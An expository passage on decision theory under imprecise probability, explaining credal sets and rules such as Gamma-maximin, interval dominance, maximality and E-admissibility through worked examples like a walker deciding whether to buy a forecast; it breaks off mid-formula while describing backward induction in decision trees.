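# Planning with sets of admissible plans and measures of their robustness

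## What it means to plan for a set instead of a single best plan

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, planning means working out in advance what to do when later choices will depend on events the planner cannot control. A planning method starts from a model, which lists the available actions, the events that may follow, their probabilities and the value of each outcome. Most methods then return the single plan that scores best in that model. A smaller group of methods returns every plan that passes a stated test, and some of them also measure how wrong the model could be before a given plan would fail the test. Philosophers, computer scientists and engineers have contributed to this smaller group, and their terms sometimes conflict.

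### A walk in the lake district

*Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) uses a small problem that contains most of the basic ideas. Someone is going for a walk in the Lake District tomorrow, when it may rain, and must decide whether to take a waterproof. Before deciding, the walker can buy today's newspaper, which costs $c$ and forecasts either rain or no rain. With the waterproof, the walk has a utility of 10 if it rains and 15 if it stays dry. Without it, the utility is 5 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. Utility measures how much the walker values each outcome, and buying the newspaper subtracts $c$ from it.

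A decision tree shows such a problem in time order from left to right, with a square at each choice, a circle at each uncertain event and a utility at the end of every path. A plan, often called a strategy or policy, is a complete rule for what to do at every decision point that may come up. "Buy the newspaper, then take the waterproof only if it predicts rain" is a plan, but "buy the newspaper" alone is not, because it leaves out the choice about the waterproof. The tree contains six plans: two without the newspaper, and four with it, since the walker can either take or leave the waterproof after each of the two forecasts.

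A plan's expected utility is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. An even chance of 10 or 15, for example, has an expected utility of 12.5. Huntley and Troffaes suppose that the newspaper predicts rain with probability 0.6, and that the probability of rain is 0.7 after a forecast of rain and 0.2 after a dry forecast. The overall chance of rain is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

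The usual way to solve the tree is backward induction, which settles the last choices first. After a forecast of rain, taking the waterproof gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 11.5 and going without gives 9.5, so the walker should take it. After a dry forecast, taking it gives 14 and going without gives 17, so the walker should leave it. Following the forecast is therefore worth 0.6 × 11.5 + 0.4 × 17 = 13.7, less the price of the newspaper.

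| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| No newspaper, take the waterproof | 12.5 |
| No newspaper, leave the waterproof | 12.5 |
| Newspaper, take the waterproof whatever it predicts | 12.5 − c |
| Newspaper, leave the waterproof whatever it predicts | 12.5 − c |
| Newspaper, take the waterproof only if it predicts rain | 13.7 − c |
| Newspaper, take the waterproof only if it predicts dry weather | 11.3 − c |

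Buying is best below a price of 1.2, and not buying is best above it.

### What the single answer leaves out

At a price of 1 the method returns one line: buy the newspaper and follow it. Nothing in that line shows how much it owes to the three probabilities. The dependence is easy to work out in a problem this small. The waterproof gains 5 in the rain and costs 5 in the dry, so when the chance of rain is $p$ it is worth $5(2p-1)$ more than going without. A forecast has value only when it changes what the walker does. Write $s$ for the chance that the newspaper predicts rain, $a$ for the chance of rain after that prediction and $b$ for the chance of rain after a dry forecast. As long as $a$ is above one half and $b$ below it, the highest price worth paying is

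$$c^* = \min\{\,5s(2a-1),\; 5(1-s)(1-2b)\,\}.$$

The term in $a$ is the gain over never taking the waterproof, and the term in $b$ is the gain over always taking it. With the original numbers, both equal 1.2. If the forecaster is slightly worse, with $a$ at 0.6 and $b$ at 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.6. At a price of 1, the best plan is then to skip the newspaper and leave the waterproof at home, which gives 12.8, against 12.4 for buying the newspaper and following the forecast. Shifting two probabilities by one tenth each changes which plan is best, and few walkers know their newspaper's record that precisely.

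The tie between the two plans without a newspaper is just as easily broken. It holds only because the chance of rain is exactly 0.5. The plan with the waterproof is better if the chance is 0.51 and worse if it is 0.49.

### Credal sets, bounds and regret

A planner that doesn't know the exact probabilities can use a credal set, which is the set of probability distributions that its evidence does not rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee in which each member holds one exact probability function. Suppose the shop has sold out of newspapers and the walker is prepared to say only that the chance of rain lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Every value in that range then belongs to the credal set.

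A plan now has a range of expected utilities. The smallest is its lower expectation and the largest its upper expectation. For taking the waterproof they are 12 and 13, and for leaving it they are 11 and 14. Leaving it is better if the chance of rain is 0.4 and worse if the chance is 0.6, so the evidence does not say which plan to prefer. (When Huntley and Troffaes put a credal set on the full tree, the single threshold of 1.2 widens into a range of prices at which buying and not buying are both defensible.)

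Regret is the gap between a plan's value and the value of the best plan under the same distribution or scenario. If the chance of rain is 0.6, taking the waterproof gives 12 and leaving it gives 11, so leaving it has a regret of 1. In the scenario where it rains, leaving it has a regret of 5.

### Decisions that repeat

A tree suits a handful of choices. For decisions that recur, planners usually use a Markov decision process, in which the system is always in one of a set of states and its future depends only on the present state and the actions still to come. Milani Fard and Pineau (2011) wrote *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* with medical treatment in mind, so the example here is a patient. The state is the patient's condition at a visit, such as "ill" or "in remission", and the actions are the treatments available in that state. A transition probability is the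 chance that a treatment moves the patient from one state to another, say 0.3 from "ill" to "in remission". Each step brings a reward, perhaps 1 for a month without symptoms. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 one step from now and 0.81 two steps from now.

A plan in this setting gives each state an action. If $R(s,a)$ is the average reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $T(s,a,s')$ the chance of moving on to state $s'$, the value of the best plan satisfies

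$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s') \Big].$$

The best plan takes the action with the highest value. It discards the runner-up, whether that action's value is lower by half or by a thousandth.

### Two reasons for returning a set

Sometimes the evidence is not enough to rank the plans, as with the walker without a newspaper or a doctor whose model rests on a small trial. Milani Fard and Pineau point out that the gap between the best treatment and the next best may be too small for the data to establish. The planner should then return every treatment that might be best. Huntley and Troffaes observe that this differs from a tie. Suppose the utility of a dry walk without the waterproof rises from 20 to 20.1. A walker who puts the chance of rain at exactly 0.5 was indifferent before and now prefers to leave the waterproof behind. A walker who can only place the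 chance between 0.4 and 0.6 still cannot rank the two plans.

In other cases the model ranks the plans well, but several are good enough and someone wants to choose among them. A doctor may know about a patient's other illnesses, or the patient may care about side effects that the model omits. The planner then states a slack, the largest acceptable loss relative to the best plan, and returns every plan within it. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example from mathematical optimisation. The goal is to maximise $x_1$ when neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ may exceed 100 and their sum must be at least 101. (The paper prints the last inequality the other way round, which its own solutions contradict.) Every point with $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2$ between 1 and 100 is optimal. If one edge of the region is tilted slightly, so that its corner moves from (100,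 100) to (99, 100), the only optimum left is (100, 1). Anyone who also cares about $x_2$ could give up 1 per cent of $x_1$ to raise $x_2$ from 1 to 100, but a solver that reports only the optimum would not reveal this trade.

The two reasons lead to sets that behave differently as knowledge improves. Suppose the walker learns that the chance of rain is exactly 0.52. Taking the waterproof is now worth 12.4 and leaving it 12.2, so a set that existed only because of ignorance shrinks to one plan. A set with a slack of 0.25 still contains both plans. The slack also bounds the loss from choosing any plan in the set, provided that the model is right, whereas a set that reflects weak evidence has no such bound unless someone derives one separately. A method can serve both purposes, though Milani Fard and Pineau limit their algorithms to near-optimal choice and leave uncertainty about the model to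 later work.

### A list of plans, or a set of allowed actions

The set can be a list of whole plans, as in Huntley and Troffaes, or it can be given state by state. Milani Fard and Pineau use the second form, which they call a non-deterministic policy, or set-valued policy. It gives each state a non-empty set of allowed actions, and the user picks among them on every visit. This form is far more compact. With twenty states and two allowed actions in each, forty entries represent 2²⁰ plans, a little over a million.

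Converting a list of plans into allowed actions can admit worse plans, because the user may then combine pieces of different plans. For example, in two of the plans the user buys the newspaper and ignores it, and each is worth 12.5 − c. Converting these two into allowed actions permits both choices after either forecast. The user could then take the waterproof only when the newspaper predicts dry weather, which is the worst of the six plans, worth 11.3 − c.

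Milani Fard and Pineau therefore attach their guarantee to the worst-case value of a set, the value if the user takes the least favourable allowed action every time. This guarantee can force the planner to exclude acceptable plans. Suppose the walker has bought the newspaper and insists on at least 12 − c. Three of the four remaining plans qualify, but no set of allowed actions contains exactly those three. The planner can leave the choice open after a forecast of rain or after a dry forecast, but leaving it open after both also allows the fourth plan, which falls below the minimum. A list of plans can include all three, but it has to name each one.

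### Where the idea comes from

The argument that weak evidence justifies using sets began in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* traces it to John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size. Isaac Levi built a theory of choice on this idea in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974). Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes two people who might both report a range. The first is committed to a single probability but has not identified it, while the second has considered the evidence and declines to settle on any single number. The first person has a best option, but the second may not, and on Levi's account can choose from the set without claiming that the chosen option beats the rest.

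The idea of looking for a set of good-enough plans came from operations research. Hopkins, Brill and Wong (1981), in *Generating Alternative Solutions for Dynamic Programming Models of Water Resources Problems*, credit an early version to Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba, who in 1960 proposed searching for the second-best policy, the third-best and so on, partly because a policy that is second best in an approximate model may be better in the real system. Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, criticised planners for building models to obtain "the answer". He argued that the models left out important parts of the problem, so the best real plan might be one that the model scored as inferior, and he wanted optimisation to supply alternatives for people to examine. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, generated such alternatives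 with a land-use model from a regional planning commission and found drastically different land-use patterns that all performed well on the modelled objectives. This supports Brill's argument only in part, because whether a planner would find one of those patterns better on the unmodelled issues depends on the planner.

Cozman and Krotkov (1996), in *Quasi-Bayesian Strategies for Efficient Plan Generation*, added the requirement that a plan include information about the robustness of its actions. In their example, a robot strikes an object and judges from the sound whether it is metal or plastic. After each strike, the robot either names the material or strikes again. Its initial credal set is built from normal distributions with means from −5 to 5, on a scale where zero divides the two materials. One strike narrows the spread of means from 10 to 2, and a second narrows it to about 1.1. If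 the same action is best across the whole set, the decision is robust. If the set straddles the boundary between stopping and striking again, both actions are defensible, and the robot takes one of them but treats the decision as fragile. Cozman and Krotkov prove, though only for this kind of measuring problem, that this can also save computation, because there is no point in locating the boundary more finely than the width of the credal set.

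### What "admissible" means

Several of these authors call a plan that stays in the set "admissible", a word that already had a meaning in statistics. Statisticians call a decision admissible if it is undominated, meaning that no other decision does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. This test uses no probabilities, and many plans pass it. When the newspaper costs 1, the test removes only the two plans of buying the newspaper and ignoring it. It keeps the perverse plan of taking the waterproof only after a dry forecast, because that plan does better on days when the forecast is wrong. Yet anyone who thinks the forecast is right more often than not, whether it predicts rain or dry weather, must rank the perverse plan below following the forecast.

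Cozman and Krotkov call plans admissible when expected loss cannot rank them, because each of two plans does better than the other under some distribution in the credal set. Levi's term "E-admissible" is stricter, since it requires a plan to be the best of all those available under at least one distribution. Another kind of set contains the plans within a stated slack of the best, and it needs no credal set. To cover both probability-based and slack-based methods, an admissible set can be defined as the plans that pass a stated test, either because no rival is clearly better or because they fall within a stated slack of the best. This definition still needs a rule for what counts as "clearly better", and different rules keep different plans.

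## Stating the uncertainty and choosing the rule for what counts as admissible

Before computing a set of plans, the planner has to decide which distributions belong in the credal set and when a rival plan counts as clearly better. The walker in the Lake District faced one uncertain event and gave a range for its probability. Most problems have more than two states, or complete ways for the uncertain events to turn out, and the evidence about them comes in different forms.

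### Ways of stating the uncertainty

The simplest way to state the uncertainty is to give a probability interval for each state. The credal set then contains every probability distribution that respects all the intervals. Intervals suit evidence about one state at a time, such as a frequency with a margin of error. Bounds on expected payoffs can also represent disagreement between experts. In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) give the example of experts who each estimate the expected payoff of several stocks. The credal set contains every distribution under which each stock's expected payoff lies between its lowest and highest estimates.

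Bounds that people state separately may contradict each other. If three states each have a lower bound of 0.4, no distribution satisfies all three bounds, because the probabilities would sum to at least 1.2. Troffaes (2018) explains in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* that someone who used such bounds as buying prices would pay more for a collection of bets than it could ever return. A bound can also be looser than the others imply. If one state has an upper bound of 0.9 and the other two have lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.2, the first state's probability cannot exceed 0.7. Solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, reveals both faults. Standard software does this quickly.

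Some evidence supports a group of states without showing how to divide the probability among them. Jansen and colleagues describe a traveller who is at least 80 per cent sure of having dinner in some restaurant tonight but knows nothing about the restaurants in town. A belief function assigns the probability to the group as a whole. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, explains that the lower expectation is then easy to calculate by multiplying each group's probability by the worst utility in that group and adding up the results.

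Sometimes the planner has one well-supported distribution, $\pi_0$, but does not fully trust it. Contamination suits this case. The planner picks a share $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 and admits every distribution of the form

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon\,\pi,$$

where $\pi$ can be any distribution at all. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the reference distribution accounts for nine tenths of the probability and the last tenth could fall anywhere. In the worst case for a plan, that tenth all falls on the plan's worst state, so the lower expectation is $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the expected utility under $\pi_0$ plus $\varepsilon$ times the lowest utility.

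The share $\varepsilon$ can be set from data. Jansen and colleagues point out that the imprecise Dirichlet model, a method for learning probabilities from counts, is equivalent to contamination with the observed frequencies as the reference. After $N$ observations, $\varepsilon = s/(N+s)$, where $s$ is a constant that the planner chooses, often 1 or 2. If $s$ is 2, ten observations give a share of 1/6 and thirty give 1/16. Without counts, $\varepsilon$ is a judgement about how far to trust the model, and the planner should be able to explain the basis for it.

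When decisions repeat, the uncertain quantities are the transition probabilities, and each combination of state and action can have its own interval. Suppose that 12 of 40 patients on a treatment moved from "ill" to "in remission". The estimate is 0.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.44. With 120 of 400 patients, the interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.34. Treatments that few patients have tried therefore get wide intervals. The planner also chooses the confidence level, and a higher level widens the set. The simplest assumption is that every interval varies on its own. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, call such bounds "separately specified" and show that they keep the optimisation linear in a decision tree. But this assumption can make the set too wide. If a flaw in the trial pushed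 all the estimates in the same direction, the set would include combinations of high and low values that are inconsistent with the evidence.

For some questions, such as the state of the economy in ten years, the planner may have only a list of scenarios without probabilities. Such a list corresponds to the widest credal set, which contains every distribution over the scenarios. Denœux gives payoffs for five stocks under three economic scenarios. One stock never pays more than another and sometimes pays less, so the investor can drop it, but can't rule out any of the other four from the payoffs alone. Giving each scenario equal weight would narrow the credal set to one distribution, but the choice would then depend on how the list divides the possibilities, which is not evidence about the economy. In Denœux's example, equal weights favour the fourth stock, but they favour the second if the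 first scenario is split into two versions that differ only in whether there is life on Mars.

A list can also consist of probability distributions, one for each forecasting model or expert. The planner must then decide whether the credal set also includes averages of these distributions, and that decision can change which plans are admissible.

People may find it easier to say what they would choose than to state probabilities. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, start from the options a person definitely rejects and find the probability distributions compatible with those rejections. Suppose someone can choose a bet that pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't happen and nothing otherwise, or a sure 0.6, and she definitely rejects the sure 0.6. The event's probability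 must then be above 0.6 or below 0.4. She believes one outcome is clearly more likely but doesn't know which. No single interval can express this belief, because an interval that covers both ranges also covers 0.5, which her rejection rules out.

### Four rules

The rules apply equally to single actions and to whole plans, since a plan also yields a definite utility in each state. Write $K$ for the credal set and $E_P[a]$ for the expected utility of option $a$ under the distribution $P$. The lower and upper expectations are

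$$\underline{E}[a]=\min_{P\in K}E_P[a], \qquad \overline{E}[a]=\max_{P\in K}E_P[a].$$

Gamma-maximin picks the option with the highest lower expectation. The name comes from statistics, where $\Gamma$ often stands for the set of distributions.

Interval dominance drops an option only if its upper expectation is below a rival's lower expectation. It keeps $a$ when

$$\overline{E}[a] \ge \underline{E}[b] \quad \text{for every rival } b.$$

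This test compares the best case for one option with the worst case for another, even if the two cases arise under different distributions. Maximality compares the options under the same distribution each time. It drops $a$ if a single rival $b$ has a higher expected utility under every distribution in $K$, which is the condition $\underline{E}[b-a]>0$. It therefore keeps $a$ when

$$\text{for every rival } b \text{ there is a } P \in K \text{ with } E_P[a]\ge E_P[b].$$

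E-admissibility reverses the order of the two requirements. It keeps $a$ when

$$\text{there is a } P \in K \text{ with } E_P[a]\ge E_P[b] \text{ for every rival } b.$$

Maximality can admit an option that does better than one rival under one distribution and better than another under a different one, whereas E-admissibility requires a single distribution under which the option does at least as well as all its rivals.

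Troffaes proves which of the resulting sets contain the others. Every E-admissible option is maximal, because no rival has a higher expectation under the distribution that makes it best. Every maximal option survives interval dominance, because a rival whose lower expectation exceeds the option's upper expectation is ahead under every distribution. Every Gamma-maximin option is also maximal, because a rival that was ahead under every distribution in a closed credal set would have a higher lower expectation, but it need not be E-admissible.

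E-admissibility alone can admit an option that another option matches or beats in every state. Such an option can tie for best under a distribution that gives zero probability to the states where it does worse. Troffaes removes these options first, using the older statistical test of admissibility.

The rules differ in how much computation they need. With $n$ options, Gamma-maximin needs $n$ linear programs, one for each lower expectation. Interval dominance needs $2n-1$, because it also computes an upper expectation for every option except the Gamma-maximin winner, which cannot be dropped. Maximality compares options in pairs and needs up to $n^2-n$. E-admissibility needs only $n$, even though it considers all the rivals at once. Each program checks whether any distribution satisfies both the constraints that define the credal set and the requirement that one particular option be at least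 as good as every other. Kikuti and colleagues trace this technique to Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli, whose work attracted little notice until two groups independently arrived at the same idea.

For a hundred plans, this means 100 linear programs for Gamma-maximin or E-admissibility, 199 for interval dominance and as many as 9,900 for maximality. Troffaes and Denœux both recommend running interval dominance first to screen out plans quickly. If ten plans remain, maximality needs at most 90 more programs, so the total falls from as many as 9,900 to at most 289. For belief functions, maximality needs only sums while E-admissibility still needs linear programs, which is why Denœux describes E-admissibility as requiring much more computation than maximality.

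### Five actions and three states

Kikuti and colleagues illustrate the rules with five actions and three states. The probability of $x_1$ lies between 0.1 and 0.35, that of $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4, and that of $x_3$ between 0.35 and 0.65. The table gives the utilities and the bounds that follow from them.

| Quantity | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_4$ | $a_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility in $x_1$ | 9 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
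| Utility in $x_2$ | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Utility in $x_3$ | 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Lower expectation | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5 | 4.2 | 4.15 |
| Upper expectation | 5.6 | 6.45 | 5 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

To find the lower expectation of $a_1$, put as much probability as possible on its worst state, $x_3$. That uses 0.65 and leaves 0.35 for the other two. The best state, $x_1$, must have at least 0.1, and the remaining 0.25 goes to $x_2$. The result is 0.1 × 9 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.65 × 1 = 3.3. The other bounds follow in the same way. (The paper rounds the lower expectation of $a_5$ to 4.2.)

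Gamma-maximin selects $a_3$, whose lower expectation of 5 is the highest in the table. Interval dominance eliminates any option whose upper expectation is below 5. This eliminates only $a_4$, at 4.7, so $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_5$ remain admissible.

Maximality also drops $a_4$. Writing $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ for the probabilities of the states, the expected utility of $a_4$ minus that of $a_3$ is $2p_1-1$. Since $p_1$ is at most 0.35, the difference is never above −0.3, and $a_3$ is better throughout. (The paper prints this maximum as 3/10, without the minus sign, but draws the right conclusion.)

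It also drops $a_5$, which interval dominance keeps. The expected utility of $a_2$ minus that of $a_5$ is $3p_3-2p_1-p_2$. This difference is smallest at the distribution (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), where $a_2$ gives 4.3 and $a_5$ gives 4.25, so $a_2$ is always ahead by at least 0.05. Interval dominance keeps $a_5$ because it compares expectations from different distributions. The upper expectation of $a_5$, 5.1, occurs at (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), where $a_2$ gives 6.

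No action beats $a_1$, $a_2$ or $a_3$ throughout, so these three are maximal. They are also E-admissible, since each is the best of the five somewhere in the credal set:

| Distribution | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_4$ | $a_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) | **5.6** | 4.3 | 5 | 4.7 | 4.25 |
| (0.1, 0.25, 0.65) | 3.3 | **6.45** | 5 | 4.2 | 4.95 |
| (0.325, 0.2, 0.475) | 4.8 | 4.8 | **5** | 4.65 | 4.225 |

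The credal set is a hexagon when drawn as a flat figure. Its corners are the extreme distributions, and lower and upper expectations always occur there. At five of the corners another action is better than $a_3$, and at the sixth $a_3$ only ties with $a_1$. But $a_3$ is best in a small triangle covering about 8 per cent of the hexagon's area. A planner who tried only the corners could easily overlook this triangle, which is why the test for E-admissibility searches the whole set. Robustness is measured in a later step, and one possible measure is the size of the region in which an action is best.

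### When the credal set is too narrow or too wide

The same five actions show how the survivors depend on the width of the set. Replace the intervals with contamination of a reference distribution, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which lies inside them. Under the reference, $a_2$ is best at 5.5, and $a_3$ is next at 5. The lead of $a_2$ over $a_3$ is therefore 0.5, but in state $x_1$ it is 5 behind. The smallest value of its lead over the contaminated set is

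$$0.5(1-\varepsilon)-5\varepsilon = 0.5-5.5\varepsilon,$$

which stays positive until $\varepsilon$ reaches 1/11, or about 0.09. Up to that point $a_2$ removes $a_3$. Similar calculations for the other pairs, together with the search for a distribution that makes each action best, give the following sets.

| $\varepsilon$ | Gamma-maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $a_2$ | $a_2$ | $a_2$ |
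| 0.1 | $a_3$ | $a_2, a_3$ | $a_2, a_3$ |
| 0.2 | $a_3$ | $a_1, a_2, a_3$ | $a_1, a_2, a_3$ |
| 0.3 | $a_3$ | $a_1, a_2, a_3$ | $a_1, a_2, a_3, a_5$ |
| 0.4 | $a_3$ | $a_1, a_2, a_3$ | all five |

At 0.05 the planner gets the same answer as from the reference distribution alone, so the credal set has added nothing. If this happens in many decisions, the set is probably too narrow. A single admissible plan in one decision is weak evidence of that, because the plan may be much better than its rivals. The planner can tell the two explanations apart by widening the set and running the test again.

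When nearly every plan is admissible, as under maximality here at 0.4, the set is too wide to help with the choice. This can happen because the evidence is weak or because the bounds were set carelessly, for example by letting quantities vary separately within their intervals when a common cause links them. More data will narrow the set if the bounds came from a small sample. With the imprecise Dirichlet model and $s = 2$, ten observations divided 2, 3 and 5 among the states leave $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ admissible, while thirty in the same proportions leave only $a_2$. A planner should not adjust $\varepsilon$ to get a convenient number of admissible plans, because the set would then no longer describe the evidence.

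Troffaes notes that shrinking the credal set never adds options to the choice sets of E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance. Gamma-maximin lacks this property and usually returns one option even under complete ignorance. In the table, its choice changes from $a_2$ to $a_3$ as the credal set widens and then stays there. A planner who sees only the Gamma-maximin choice therefore cannot tell whether the evidence was strong or weak.

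### A cautious choice that is never best

The Gamma-maximin choice is also E-admissible in the five-action example, but not in an example that Kikuti and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. In that example, an event has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. One action has the highest expected utility when the probability is 0.5 or less, and another when it is 0.5 or more. A third action has the highest lower expectation but is not best under any distribution in the set.

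Payoffs from a similar example by Jansen and colleagues show how this can happen. One option pays 1 if an event occurs, another pays 1 if it does not, and each pays nothing otherwise. A third option pays 0.4 for certain. If the event's probability is known only to lie between 0.25 and 0.75, each bet has a lower expectation of 0.25, so Gamma-maximin picks the sure payment. Yet at every probability in that range, at least one of the bets has an expectation of 0.5 or more, which is higher than the sure payment.

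Maximality keeps the sure payment too, because neither bet is better across the whole range of probabilities. The sure payment is better than the bet on the event when the event's probability is below 0.4, and better than the bet against the event when that probability is above 0.6. E-admissibility removes the sure payment because no single distribution makes it better than both bets.

### Maximality or E-admissibility

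Whether to keep the sure payment divides the defenders of the two rules. The argument for E-admissibility, which Levi introduced and Seidenfeld has defended, begins with what the planner knows. If an option is best under no distribution that the evidence allows, the planner can be certain that something else on the list has a higher expected utility, without knowing which option that is. (Seidenfeld also objects to Gamma-maximin because of how it behaves over a sequence of decisions.)

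Lotteries strengthen this argument. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between the two bets has an expected payoff of 0.5 whatever the probability of the event, which is more than 0.4. Troffaes makes the same point with a maximal option that pays 2.35 whether a coin of uncertain bias lands heads or tails. A lottery over two other options, with weights of 20 and 80 per cent, has an expected payoff of 2.4 in either case. He also proves that no lottery can beat an E-admissible option in this way. An E-admissible option is at least as good as each rival under some distribution, so it is at least as good as any weighted average of those rivals under the same distribution.

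A similar case arises in the five-action example at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, where maximality readmits $a_4$, whose payoffs in the three states are 6, 4 and 4. A lottery that selects $a_1$ with probability one quarter and $a_3$ with probability three quarters has expected payoffs of 6, 5.5 and 4. It matches $a_4$ in the first and third states and does better in the second, so a planner willing to use lotteries has little reason to keep $a_4$.

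Peter Walley, who developed maximality in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), interprets the lower expectation of a gamble as its buying price, the highest price a person is prepared to pay for it. Preferring $b$ to $a$ then means being willing to pay something to exchange $a$ for $b$, which requires the lower expectation of $b-a$ to be positive. On this view, a planner has grounds to reject an option only when there is a specific rival worth paying to switch to. The holder of the sure 0.4 has no such rival. Knowing that one of the two bets is better is little help when the holder cannot tell which, because switching to the bet on the event loses 0.15 in expectation if the event's probability is 0.25, and switching to the other bet loses the same amount if the probability is 0.75.

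A defender of E-admissibility can answer that the lottery is worth switching to, but only if the planner can use a lottery and is willing to judge it before the coin lands. Once the coin has landed, the planner holds one of the two bets, with a lower expectation of 0.25. A hospital or a water authority might also find it hard to justify choosing a treatment or a reservoir by lot. Where lotteries are acceptable, much of the dispute disappears. Jansen and colleagues cite Walley's result that the two rules select the same options once all lotteries are available, and Troffaes notes that they also agree whenever there are only two options. One difference remains even with lotteries. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that if a credal set leaves out part of its boundary, pairwise comparisons, unlike E-admissibility, may fail to identify the options that are best under some distribution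 in the set.

When a committee supplies the distributions, Jansen and colleagues interpret an option as E-admissible if at least one expert ranks it first. They interpret it as maximal if, for each rival, at least one expert prefers the option to that rival; different experts may do this for different rivals. If the committee in the five-action example has two members, with distributions (0.1, 0.25, 0.65) and (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), the first member prefers $a_2$ to all the other actions and the second prefers $a_1$. Action $a_3$ is still maximal, because the first member prefers it to $a_1$ and the second prefers it to $a_2$. It is not E-admissible if the credal set contains only the two opinions, but it is if the set also contains their weighted averages. With a weight of 0.3 on the first opinion and 0.7 on the second, $a_3$ is worth 5, against 4.91 for $a_1$ and about 4.95 for $a_2$. Levi's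 original definition used sets that include such averages, whereas Decadt and colleagues allow sets without them. Anyone who applies E-admissibility to a list of expert opinions or forecasting models should therefore say which kind of set they used.

Jansen and colleagues also propose a rule between the two. The planner may use different distributions to compare an option with different rivals, but sets a limit on how far apart those distributions can be. A limit of zero gives E-admissibility, and a limit as wide as the credal set gives maximality. With only the two bets as rivals, the sure payment of 0.4 is at least as good as one bet if the event's probability is at most 0.4, and at least as good as the other if it is at least 0.6. The sure payment is therefore admissible only if the planner allows distributions that differ by 0.2 in that probability. This is a reasonable way to separate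 options that narrowly miss being best from those that depend on widely different opinions, though the planner has to justify one more number.

### What the axioms add

De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, starts with choices alone rather than with a credal set and a rule. A choice function takes any finite list of options and returns those it does not reject. De Bock asks what properties such a function must have for its choices to match one of the rules under some set of distributions.

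Both rules satisfy a group of basic conditions that he calls Archimedean, which include consistency requirements on preferences and a continuity condition. The continuity condition is roughly that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another would pay some small amount to get the preferred one instead. Adding one further property singles out one of the rules.

Maximality follows from the property that an option survives on the full list exactly when it would survive against each rival alone. The sure payment of 0.4 survives under this rule because it survives against either bet. E-admissibility follows from a different property, called mixing. In effect, if a person would reject an option once mixtures of its rivals were available, they must also reject it without those mixtures. This rules out the sure payment, because a mixture of the two bets beats it.

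De Bock proves that a choice function that satisfies the basic conditions and has both properties must maximise expected utility under a single distribution. A planner whose credal set contains more than one distribution must therefore give up one of the two properties. The rules may still agree on a particular list, as they do for the five actions under Kikuti and colleagues' intervals, but they will disagree on some other list.

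The theorem leaves open which property to give up. Mixing matters more when the planner can use lotteries or blends of plans, for example when a water authority can divide its budget between two schemes and the benefits scale with the money spent. There is then little reason to keep a plan that a blend would beat. The pairwise property matters more when the planner must explain each rejection to the people who proposed the plan. Under maximality, the planner can always name one available rival that is better under every distribution in the set, but under E-admissibility there may be no such rival.

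## Computing the admissible plans in a decision tree

The rules for admissibility apply to any finite list of options, so the most direct way to solve a decision tree is to list every plan, work out its utility in each state, and apply the chosen rule once to the whole list. Huntley and Troffaes call this the normal form method. The alternative is a form of backward induction. The planner starts at the last decisions, applies the rule to the partial plans available there, and keeps the admissible ones. The planner then moves back one step, combines these into longer partial plans, and applies the rule again, repeating this until it reaches the root. Ordinary backward induction passes back only the best expected utility from each node. With a credal set, a single number is not enough, so the planner passes back a set of partial plans.

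Listing every plan works for the walker's six plans but soon becomes impractical as trees grow. If every path through the tree contains at least $n$ decisions, each with at least two options, the tree contains at least $2^n$ plans. With ten decisions that is 1,024 plans, and finding the maximal ones could take more than a million pairwise comparisons. The number of plans is usually far higher than this bound, because a plan must also specify what to do after events that may never happen. With five yes-or-no decisions, each followed by a two-way event, a plan consists of 31 choices, one for each history of events that could precede a decision, so the tree contains more than two billion plans.

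### The lake district under contamination

Huntley and Troffaes solve the walker's problem backwards with maximality. They contaminate the original probabilities, $P_0$, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which leaves a tenth of the probability free. After an event $A$, the lower expectation of an option $X$ is

$$\underline{E}[X \mid A]=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,E_0[X 1_A]+\varepsilon \min_A X}{(1-\varepsilon)\,P_0(A)+\varepsilon},$$

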